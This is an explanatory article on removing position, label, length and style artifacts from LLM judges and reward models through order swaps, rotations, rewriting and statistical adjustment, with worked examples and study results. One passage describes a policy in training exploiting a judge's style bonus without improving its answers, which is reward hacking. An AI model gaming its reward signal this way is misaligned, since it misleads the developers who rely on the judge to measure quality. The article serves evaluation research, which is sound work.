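# Symmetrization as a defense against judge artifacts: order swaps, label permutation, paraphrasing and length adjustment

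## Judge artifacts and how averaging cancels them

Symmetrization is a way to make a judge's verdict independent of features that have no bearing on quality. A judge is anyone or anything that scores or compares answers: a language model, a reward model trained on human preferences, a human rater, or a test together with its scoring rule. The verdicts of all these judges depend on which answer comes first, which letter marks it, how it is worded and how long it is. A systematic effect of such a feature on the verdict is a judge artifact. To symmetrize a judge, an evaluator identifies the irrelevant change, applies it, and combines the results so that its effect cancels. The aim is invariance, meaning that the change does not alter the verdict on the same content.

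Judges' verdicts can contain noise as well as artifacts. A language model that samples its output can give two different verdicts on the same prompt, and so can a tired rater. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this noise but not an artifact, which biases the verdict in the same direction each time. If a judge favors the first answer, a hundred repetitions in the same order give a more precise average that is still biased toward that answer.

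### Judges, reward models and policies

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), an early systematic study of language models as judges, describes two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many systems because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss subtle differences, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

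Developers also use such verdicts to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then ask people which of two answers they prefer, and fit a reward model to those preferences. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of writing better answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language-model judges can replace the reward model, and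 that they also pick the best of several candidate answers when a system is in use.

Most of the mathematics of pairwise judging starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score s, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The model is easier to work with in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, log-odds of 2 mean a chance of about 88%, and log-odds of −1 mean a chance of about 27%. On this scale, the log-odds that A beats B equal s(A) − s(B), so adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions. Score differences are therefore identifiable, as Liu and colleagues note, meaning that enough comparisons would determine them, but absolute scores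 are not.

The model has room for an artifact. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term b, a constant that goes to whichever answer comes first:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + b, if A comes first

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) − b, if B comes first

The judge favours the first answer if b is positive and the second if b is negative. Each judge has its own value of b.

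### Three ways to remove an artifact

The most direct method is to average the judge's results over changed versions of the prompt. In an order swap, the judge compares the same two answers once in each order, and the evaluator combines the two results. Feng and colleagues call this a "symmetrized evaluation protocol". The swap also provides a simple diagnostic, the flip rate, which is the share of answer pairs for which the preferred answer changes with the order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports flip rates from 24% to 53% across four judges under forced choice. Evaluators can also average over different answer labels, orderings of longer lists and wordings of the instructions. Single-answer grading needs averaging too, because a list of possible scores in the prompt has an order, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026)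 documents position bias in this kind of rubric-based grading.

Statistical adjustment leaves the answers as they are and works on the verdicts afterwards. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write down the model that a practitioner would naturally reach for. It is the Bradley-Terry model with a position term and one extra term for each suspect feature x, such as length:

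log-odds that the first answer wins = s(first) − s(second) + c · (x(first) − x(second)) + b

The evaluator fits all the unknowns together, then ranks the answers by s alone. This works well for the position term. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the answer named first also comes first in the prompt. The three log-odds are s(A) − s(B) + b, s(B) − s(C) + b and s(C) − s(A) + b. They sum to 3b because the scores cancel, so b is identifiable even though no pair appeared in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove the general rule that the comparisons must link all the answers and contain at least one closed loop around which the position terms do not cancel. An order swap is the shortest such loop. However, Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot separate the coefficient c from quality when each answer exists in only one version.

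The remaining option is to rewrite every answer into a common form before the judge reads it, which is meant to remove the differences in style that the judge could react to. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tests this on complaints, each written in 36 different ways. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each version in one plain, polite and chronological style and then decides what remedy the complaint deserves. In a second arm, the model produces a plain, a formal and an everyday version and decides on each separately, and the experimenters average the outcomes. The instructions for every rewrite tell the model to keep each fact, claim and request at its original strength.

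The experimenters had to check that the rewriter met that demand, since a rewriter that removed all differences between complaints would also make the verdicts very consistent. They took strengthened and weakened versions of 200 of the complaints, standardized these too, and measured how much of the gap between strong and weak cases remained.

Rewriting can also help test whether style is causing a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematical solutions, took 72 solutions that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. It had mostly failed to follow the students' reasoning, which symmetrization cannot fix.

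### A worked example

Suppose answer A is slightly worse than answer B. A judge free of artifacts would give A log-odds of −0.3, which is a 43% chance of winning. The actual judge adds 0.8 to A's log-odds for its style, and adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first.

| | A comes first | B comes first | Mean of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality difference | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
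| Style bonus for A | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Position effect on A | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Log-odds that A wins | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability that A wins | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |

When the judge sees the pair in only one order, it strongly favors whichever answer comes first. Averaging over both orders removes this effect, since +1.5 and −1.5 cancel. The style bonus of +0.8 is the same in both orders, so averaging doesn't change it. It outweighs the true difference of −0.3, so the symmetrized judge still prefers the worse answer.

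How strongly the judge prefers A depends on how the evaluator combines the two results. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.622, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.575. Cai and colleagues prove that if a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with a position term, the mean of the log-odds recovers the score difference exactly, while the mean of the probabilities always lies closer to one half. In the example, averaging the probabilities shrinks the distance from one half to about 61% of its correct value, and a stronger position effect would shrink it further. Both averages give the same winner, so the choice matters only when the number itself is used, as a training signal or a measure of confidence. Averaging the probabilities then weakens the signal most for the judges that are most sensitive to order.

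With three or more answers, averaged probabilities can also be inconsistent with any single set of scores. If the position term is again 1.5 and the judge's scores put A ahead of B by 0.5 and B ahead of C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1.0. Averaging the probabilities and converting back to log-odds gives 0.302 for A over B, 0.302 for B over C and 0.623 for A over C. The first two add up to 0.603 rather than 0.623, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The discrepancy is small here, and Cai and colleagues likewise stress that the best-fitting scores need not be far off, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to averaged probabilities is still slightly wrong.

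Averaging log-odds requires the judge's probabilities, which an evaluator has to read from the model's output or estimate from repeated calls. If the judge gives the same verdict on every call, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

Zheng and colleagues used a cruder rule that needs only the verdicts. An answer wins if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie. If the judge in the example always names the likelier winner, it picks A in one order and B in the other, so the result is a tie. If it instead samples each verdict according to its probabilities, A wins both times with probability 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237, B wins both times with probability 0.119 × 0.731 = 0.087, and the remaining 0.676 are ties. Scoring each tie as half a win recovers the average of 0.575 exactly, because for any two probabilities p and q, the chance of two wins plus half the chance of a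 split equals (p + q)/2. If ties are dropped, A wins 0.731 of the decided cases. This doubles the apparent difference between the answers in log-odds, because the log-odds of the agreed verdicts are the sum of 2.0 and −1.0, while the symmetrized value is their mean.

The tie avoids naming the wrong winner only because the position effect outweighs the other terms combined. If the position term were 0.2, the log-odds would be 0.7 and 0.3, the judge would prefer A in both orders, and the tie rule would report a win for A, the worse answer. Consistency across orders is evidence that the position effect is weak, but it gives no information about the style bonus.

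### Averaging as a projection

The pattern in the example holds for any judge and any suitable set of changes. Write f(x) for the judge's response to an input x, for instance its log-odds for A, and G for the set of changes. The theory requires G to be a group, which means that it includes the option of changing nothing, that every change can be undone, and that two changes in a row amount to another change in the set. Swapping two answers gives a group with two members. The reorderings of a list form a group as well, with 24 members for four answers and 720 for six. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, define the orbit of x as the collection of all inputs that the changes can produce from x. The symmetrized judge responds with the average over that orbit:

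f̄(x) = the mean of f(gx) over all changes g in G

This average is invariant by construction. Applying the same changes to a changed input gx produces the same versions in a different order, and the order does not affect their mean.

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) shows that any response f splits in exactly one way into a part that the changes do not affect and a part that averages to zero over every orbit. Averaging keeps the first part and removes the second. Averaging again has no further effect, so the operation is a projection. The averaged response f̄ is also the invariant function closest to f in squared distance, so averaging changes the original judge no more than invariance requires. These results require every version in an orbit to be equally common among the inputs, which an evaluator who controls the order can arrange.

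The same geometry explains the gain in accuracy. If true quality is itself invariant, averaging lowers the mean squared error by exactly the mean square of the part it deletes (Elesedy 2021, *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*). In the example, the true value is −0.3, and the two single-order responses are off by 2.3 and −0.7, for a mean squared error of 2.89. Their average is off by 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. The difference is 2.25, the square of the 1.5 position effect. The remaining 0.64 is the square of the style bonus. The part of a judge's systematic error that remains after symmetrization or adjustment is called the residual bias.

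Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, reach the same operation from statistics. They study data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the data (rotated photographs, say) to a training set, and show that the orbit average is a conditional expectation. For a judge, this is the best prediction of its response given the two answers but not their order. Averaging therefore lowers the variance of an estimate without changing its bias. In the example, a judge that receives the answers in random order is wrong by 2.3 half of the time and by −0.7 the other half, or 0.8 on average, while the order-swapped judge is wrong by 0.8 every time. So randomizing the order of each pair, which Zheng and colleagues suggest as an alternative for large evaluations, gives the same log-odds on average as a full swap, with half as many judge calls but more scatter.

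Training the judge once on swapped copies avoids the extra calls that averaging requires, but it doesn't guarantee invariance. Lyle and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that only averaging the outputs does. Training on changed copies lowers the average error over those copies, which a model can achieve without giving each copy the same response. In their experiments, the learned invariance also failed on inputs unlike the training data. This is a concern for judges because they regularly score answers from newer models than the ones they were trained on. The computation needed for averaging grows in proportion to the number of changes.

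Six answers can be ordered in 720 ways, so nobody runs every order. The usual shortcut is rotation, which moves every item one place along, with the last item going to the front, until each has stood in every place. That takes six calls. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, show that the expected squared error has two components: the error of the complete average over all 720 orders, and an excess that comes from using only some of them. A better selection of orders reduces the excess, and rotation misses some order effects entirely. The selection does not change the error of the complete average, which includes the error from a style bonus like the one in the example.

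### When the cancellation works

All of this rests on two conditions. The changes must leave true quality alone, and the bias must vary under them.

If a change affects quality, averaging removes real information along with the artifact. Swapping the order of two complete answers is safe because their texts stay identical. Paraphrasing is riskier because a rewrite can drop a qualification, repair an error or turn a guess into an assertion. Paraphrases also do not form a group, since there is no complete list of them and no reliable way to undo one, but Lyle and colleagues note that averaging can still be used for changes that do not form a group. Chen and colleagues found that when invariance holds only approximately, averaging still reduces variance but introduces a bias that depends on how far the changed versions lie from the originals, so the overall error can rise or fall.

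The other condition explains why the style bonus survives. A's style is the same in both orders, and averaging can't separate an effect that is constant over the whole orbit from quality. To remove the bonus, the evaluator needs a change that acts on style. If rewriting both answers into a common form removed the bonus completely, the two orders would give log-odds of 1.2 and −1.8, with a mean of −0.3, and B would correctly win. If the rewriting removed only half of the bonus, the mean would be +0.1 and A would still win. In this example, the rewriting must remove more than five eighths of the bonus for B to win.

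Averaging over several styles works even if the judge prefers some of them, as long as every answer is judged in the same set of styles. If the bonus for a style does not depend on the content, every answer receives the same average bonus, which cancels when answers are compared. In single-answer grading, the bonus remains in the scores and shifts them all equally. This does not change a ranking, but it can affect which answers reach a fixed pass mark.

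### Features the evaluator sets and features the author controls

The evaluator sets the order of the answers, the letters that label them, the wording of the instructions and the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. The author of an answer controls its length, tone and formatting, and how confidently it cites authorities. A note naming an answer's source can come from either one, since the author may include it in the text or the evaluator's grading software may add it.

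Symmetrization suits features that the evaluator sets well, because the evaluator can produce every version exactly without changing the content of an answer. A feature that the answer's author controls exists in only one version, so someone has to make the others. Zheng and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find out whether judges favour their own writing. They left the question open, partly because they could not easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

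Researchers measure artifacts by altering an answer without changing its factual content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) illustrates this with a short answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote to a common-sense question. The paper alters the answer in seven ways, each in a positive and a negative direction. For prestige, bandwagon, refinement and diversity, a fixed template adds material around the answer and leaves the answer itself unchanged. For authority, verbosity and sentiment, a language model rewrites the text. Because the factual content stays the same, any change in the score should be bias. This is certain for the templates, but for the rewrites it depends on human evaluators, who noticed no measurable change in quality. Human evaluators can be unreliable too. Feng and colleagues found that people's verdicts on difficult pairs were inconsistent between the two orders about a third of the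 time.

Even identifying the feature can be hard. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by adding a rephrased copy of a list already in each answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%, which suggests a bias toward length. Xu and colleagues later found that GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, yet marked answers down for obvious filler. This judge rewards the appearance of substance, which word count measures only roughly. The same study found strong effects of this kind in cheap judges and none in frontier ones, so an evaluator has to test each judge separately.

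The distinction matters most when the author is a policy in training. If every comparison runs in both orders, an answer's expected reward does not depend on its position, so the policy cannot gain from the judge's position bias. But the policy can change its style. If the judge gives a bonus of 0.8 for a certain style, the policy can earn it on every prompt without improving anything else, and training will push it to do so. Evaluators usually measure a judge's bias on a fixed collection of answers, the audit distribution. The answers that the policy produces after training against that judge form the policy-induced distribution, where a style that was rare in the audit may appear in almost every answer.

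## Swapping the order of two answers

Evaluators handle the order of two answers in four main ways, which differ in how many judge calls they need and how much evidence they throw away.

### Four protocols

The protocol with the fewest judge calls makes one call per pair and picks the order of the answers at random. The position effect then largely cancels in a win rate over many pairs, but it can still decide individual verdicts, and the evaluator cannot tell which ones.

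Averaging both orders takes two calls per pair. When the judge's probabilities are unavailable, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* offers a substitute that uses only its text output. The judge rates the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, and the evaluator adds the two ratings, counting a preference for A as positive and one for B as negative. If the judge prefers A by 3 in one order and B by 1 in the other, the net preference is for A.

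The money for the second call is sometimes better spent on judging a new pair. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt and never calls a tie. If swapping the order flips the verdict on a share f of pairs, judging n pairs in both orders estimates the win rate with a variance of (1 − f)/(4n). The same 2n calls could judge 2n pairs once each, in random order, with a variance of 1/(8n). Swapping is more precise only if f is above one half, so an evaluator with plenty of unused test questions usually gets a more precise estimate from random order. Swapping is the better choice when pairs are scarce, when each pair needs its own verdict, or when the evaluator wants to know the flip rate.

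The tie rule, which accepts a winner only if both verdicts agree, also takes two calls. It discards every pair on which position outweighed the judge's preference, even if the two verdicts were informative. In the summary study, where the judges had to name a winner on every call, this rule left a winner on 47% to 76% of pairs. The surviving verdicts were very coherent. When all three pairs in a set of three summaries had a consistent winner, at most 1.7% of the sets contained a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets had a consistent winner in all three pairs.

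The last protocol fits a position term. Cai and colleagues trace it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, who extended the Bradley-Terry model to order effects within a pair. The position term b multiplies the first answer's odds of winning by the constant e^b. The protocol needs only one call per pair and discards no verdicts.

This shortcut depends on the design of the comparisons and on the assumption that b is the same for every pair. If an evaluator always puts new models first and the same baseline second, b adds to every new model's measured lead, and more data of the same kind cannot separate b from the real difference. If a judge always picks the first answer, no finite value of b fits its verdicts best.

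Removing the position term leaves each judge's own preferences, which may still differ from people's. *DIAL*, the method of Cai and colleagues, therefore adds a second stage that splits the corrected scores of several judges into a ranking they share and a few directions along which they disagree. It then uses a limited number of human comparisons to find the combination of these that best matches human preference. Ranking 50 items from human comparisons alone requires estimating 49 free scores, while combining three directions requires estimating only three coefficients. With n human comparisons, the expected excess loss from estimation is then about 3/(2n) instead of 49/(2n). But if all the judges share an error, there may be no combination of their scores that matches the human ranking, and the loss from this mismatch does not shrink as n grows. Cai and colleagues therefore choose how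 much weight to give the judges by checking how well the fit predicts held-out human comparisons.

### What paired swaps identify and forced choice hides

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, combine human and language-model verdicts in one statistical model and prove what can be learned from each kind of data. If position adds a constant term b, the log-odds that A wins equal the score difference plus b in one order and minus b in the other. Half the sum of the two log-odds is therefore the score difference, and half their difference is b. With only one order, the score difference and b cannot be separated, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. A single swapped pair is enough if the judge's probabilities are known, but many pairs are needed if the judge gives only verdicts. The result also holds when ties are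 allowed, because in this model the weight of a tie cancels from the odds of A against B.

One swapped pair always produces some value of b, so an evaluator has to compare values from different kinds of pairs to check whether b is constant. Even when b is identifiable, its estimate can be poor. Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge with a position term of 4.0 on the log-odds scale used here, and their method estimated it at 2.8. This may be because the method's priors pull estimates toward zero.

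The second proof concerns forced choice, in which the judge must name a winner. Suppose a judge picks A on 60% of calls. It might never find the answers tied, or it might find A better 30% of the time, B better 20% of the time and the two tied 50% of the time, then split the ties 3:2 in favor of A. Both cases produce identical data. Breaking ties with a coin flip leaves the same ambiguity, since 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% ties also give 60% for A. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues randomly turned every tie into a win for A or B. Their model then underestimated the probability of a tie by about ten percentage points, and more data did not help. Keeping the ties removed this bias.

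Forced choice therefore makes flips hard to interpret. A flip can mean that the judge saw no difference and chose by position, or that it had a real preference but position overrode it. A tie option lets the judge report that it sees no difference, but in the summary study adding one increased the total disagreement between orders in six of eight settings. When the article came before the summaries, for example, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Its complete reversals fell to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because the wording of the tie option changed its choices between A and B.

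The tie option worked better when the judge first analyzed each summary separately in writing and then compared them on four criteria. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to judging the criteria with neither. Much of that consistency came from ties in both orders, which made up 51% to 67% of results. The judge named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. A protocol can reach perfect consistency by calling everything a tie, so a consistency rate should be reported with the share of decided pairs.

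### How often verdicts flip

The summary study used 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four models summarized each one at about a tenth of its length, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries. Four judges compared every pair in both orders under two layouts, one with the article before the summaries and one with the article after them. The table shows how often a judge under forced choice picked the same position twice. The flip rate for each layout is the sum of its two figures.

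| Judge | Article first: first summary twice | Article first: second summary twice | Article last: first summary twice | Article last: second summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, judges favored the position next to the article. Three of the four judges switched which position they favored when the article moved. The position term therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, and an evaluator who changes the layout has to refit it.

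Some flips are only noise. When the experimenters repeated identical prompts with the article last, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its forced-choice verdicts and GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. If a judge had no position effect, swapping the answers would change its verdicts about as often as repeating the prompt. Position therefore explains nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's 46% flip rate in that layout, but noise could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's 24%. GPT-OSS-120b's rates for the two kinds of flip in the table, 11.3% and 12.3%, are also almost equal, as they would be if the flips were noise.

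Zhang and colleagues measured position effects directly on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with a tie option, and report −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Their scale is half the log-odds scale, so b is −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70. If two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, it picks the second with probability 55%, 76% and 99%, respectively. Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of those pairs and the first both times on one. The prompt put the article first, and GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary, as it did with that layout in the other study.

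A flip rate also depends on how close the answers are, because a constant position bias can only reverse a preference weaker than itself. Feng and colleagues tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across thirteen judges, inconsistency roughly tripled from the easy set to the hard one. It rose from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a judge will rank several attempts by one policy, auditing it on answers of mixed quality would badly underestimate its inconsistency.

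In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. These rates include random variation and pairs where the judge called a tie in only one order, so they are not directly comparable with forced-choice flip rates. The human rate, a third on hard pairs and 14.5% on easy ones, needs even more care because different people judged the two orders, so ordinary disagreement between them counts as inconsistency.

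Most of the judges in these studies are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the tie rule lowers accuracy

Whether fewer order effects lead to better verdicts depends on what the evaluator does when the two orders produce different verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine mitigation strategies on five judges, with experiments from April to June 2025. The position swap uses the tie rule. The test sets were a sample of 400 comparisons with human labels from MT-Bench and 200 items from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The table gives the share of verdicts that match the reference label.

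| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The swap helped every judge slightly on MT-Bench but hurt every judge on LLMBar. Soumik describes the LLMBar loss as 4 to 13 points, but the results by judge show losses of 1.5 to 11.1 points. Llama does lose 13 points when the swap is combined with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. The losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remain significant after correction for multiple tests. On MT-Bench, only Gemini 2.5 Flash gained significantly from the swap alone, and that gain was not significant after the correction.

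The opposite results depend on how many of the flipped pairs are labeled ties. Suppose a judge never calls a tie itself and picks a different winner in each order. If the pair has a true winner, a single call in random order is right half the time, while the tie rule is always wrong. If the reference label is a tie, the single call is always wrong and the tie rule is right. The rule therefore raises accuracy only if more than a third of the flipped pairs are labeled ties. On LLMBar every item has a winner, so the rule loses an average of half a correct verdict per flip. In the MT-Bench sample, 97 of the 400 labels were ties. Four of the judges called only 12 to 17 ties in a single order, and 51 to 83 with the swap.

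So the loss on LLMBar comes from the tie rule. The two calls include all the information in one call, and giving half credit for each tie would restore exactly the average accuracy of the two orders. Soumik rejects half credit because later steps in a pipeline need a definite verdict, but that is a reason to avoid the tie rule in such a pipeline. Tossing a coin for the flipped pairs would recover the average accuracy of a single call. Averaging the log-odds should do better, because if the position term is constant, the sign of the average is the judge's own preference. The tie rule makes sense where a false winner does more harm than no winner, or where many pairs really are equal.

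In other cases, the swap itself causes the problem. If a judge evaluates a pair well in one order and poorly in the other, averaging mixes a good verdict with a bad one. The second call also costs money that might be better spent elsewhere. With one call and an instruction to reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar and from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench, far more than it gained from the swap.

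Better prompting can also reduce the number of ties when the order is swapped. When Soumik combined the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, ties from Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench fell from 33% to 12%, and agreement with the human labels rose to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement with the same combination, the highest in the comparison.

### Formatting bias in the same comparison

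Soumik reports position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges and calls it negligible. The score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, measured on pairs of identical answers with a tie option. A judge only has to detect that the two texts match, so the low scores do not contradict the high flip rates on close but different summaries. The same judges still changed enough verdicts on MT-Bench to produce the extra ties.

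Formatting had a much larger effect. For 50 questions, the judges compared a Markdown answer that used headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. Soumik ran every pair in both orders, so position cannot explain the result. The share preferring Markdown minus the share preferring prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Swapping the order changed these scores by at most 0.06, as expected, since a preference for Markdown favors the same answer in both orders. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

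Some of this preference could be legitimate, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is weak evidence, because one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. Still, the gap is large enough that two systems that format their answers differently could have different win rates because of formatting alone.

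### Building the symmetry into the judge

A developer who controls the judge can try to remove the order effect during training. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapt a standard reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. In GRPO, the model answers a prompt several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

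Ordinary GRPO can fail to correct a position effect. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and A is correct. Every sample is right when A comes first and wrong when B comes first. GRPO compares samples only within one order, where all the rewards are equal, so the judge learns nothing. The permutation-aware version averages the rewards over both orders together, so training reinforces the correct verdicts from one order and discourages the wrong ones from the other. This version also adds a reward when matching samples from the two orders choose the same answer, and a penalty when they do not.

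Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on four judging benchmarks and three multiple-choice ones. They report less order dependence than with earlier methods, while maintaining overall performance. The trained judge needs only one call per pair, but it isn't guaranteed to be consistent on answers unlike its training data. A judge that always prefers the longer answer also earns the consistency reward on every pair, so only the correctness reward can discourage this bias. For judging, the correctness labels come from human preferences in Chatbot Arena, so this reward passes on whatever biases those people had.

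Order-invariant attention offers a firmer guarantee. A language model normally numbers its tokens by position and lets each one attend only to earlier tokens, so the second answer can draw on the first but not the reverse. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues note that methods such as PINE modify the attention pattern or the position numbers. Set-LLM, a design from 2025, changes both. It keeps the word order within each answer but treats the answers as an unordered set. A fully invariant design gives the same result for either order, even on unfamiliar inputs, so a single call is enough.

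These changes require access to the model's weights, which rules out judges available only through a commercial interface. A model trained with ordinary attention may lose accuracy under the new pattern, so the developer has to test it again. The answers still need labels, and if the prompt uses letters, the judge may still prefer the letter A. An invariant judge never changes its verdict when the order changes, so the evaluator loses a useful warning that two answers may be too close for the judge to tell apart.

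## Reordering longer lists

Two answers have only two orders, so a single swap covers both. A list of K items has K! orders (K factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to K), which is 3,628,800 for ten items. Longer lists come up when a judge picks the best of several candidate answers and when a language model takes a multiple-choice test. Much of the research on order effects uses multiple-choice tests.

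### What rotation cancels

Rotating a list of K items takes only K calls. For four items, the calls use the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each item appears in each position once. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how language models update their beliefs on new evidence, rotates five outcomes in five calls instead of running all 120 orders.

Suppose the judge's log-probability for item i in place j is s(i) + b(j), apart from a constant shared by the whole list. Over a full rotation, each item appears in each place once, so the b(j) terms add the same total to every item and don't affect the comparison. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) uses this argument to show that averaging log-probabilities removes the position effect exactly. *BayesBench* proves the same for averaging probabilities, but assumes that each place adds a fixed amount to the probability itself. The two assumptions generally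 conflict, so the better average depends on which assumption fits the judge better.

Both proofs also assume that the effect of a place doesn't depend on which items come before or beside it. Rotation samples those relations very unevenly. In the four orders above, A precedes B three times, and A is next to B three times but never next to C. With six items, A precedes B in five of the six rotations.

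### Precedence cycles

Yuan and Yuan identify an order effect that rotation does not reduce. In a precedence cycle, the judge favors A when it comes before B, B when it comes before C, and C when it comes before A, but no single list can meet all three conditions.

Mathematically, a cycle acts on one output of the judge at a time, such as its probability for A. Suppose this probability rises by 3 percentage points for each condition that holds and falls by 3 for each that fails.

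| Order | A before B | B before C | C before A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| BCA | −3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| CAB | +3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| CBA (ABC reversed) | −3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| BAC | −3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| ACB | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The top three rows are the rotations of ABC. Moving an item from one end of the list to the other doesn't change the circular order, so all three rows give A, B, C if you start at A and wrap around at the end. Reversing the list changes the circular order to A, C, B, and the total changes sign. If the average over all six orders is 40%, an evaluator who uses the rotations of ABC gets 43%, and one who uses the rotations of CBA gets 37%. Each evaluator gets the same result from all three orders and has no reason to suspect a problem.

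*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses among three statements about an image and averages its scores over three rotations of the list. This cancels a fixed preference for any position but leaves a precedence cycle intact. Averaging over a list and its reverse would cancel the cycle, but with three items, cancelling both effects requires all six orders.

*AnyJev Technical Report* sorts the options by their text before rotating them. Sorting always picks the same circular direction, so every listing of the same options produces the same prompts and probabilities. In the example, all evaluators would now get the same figure, either 43% or 37%, and the error would be harder to notice.

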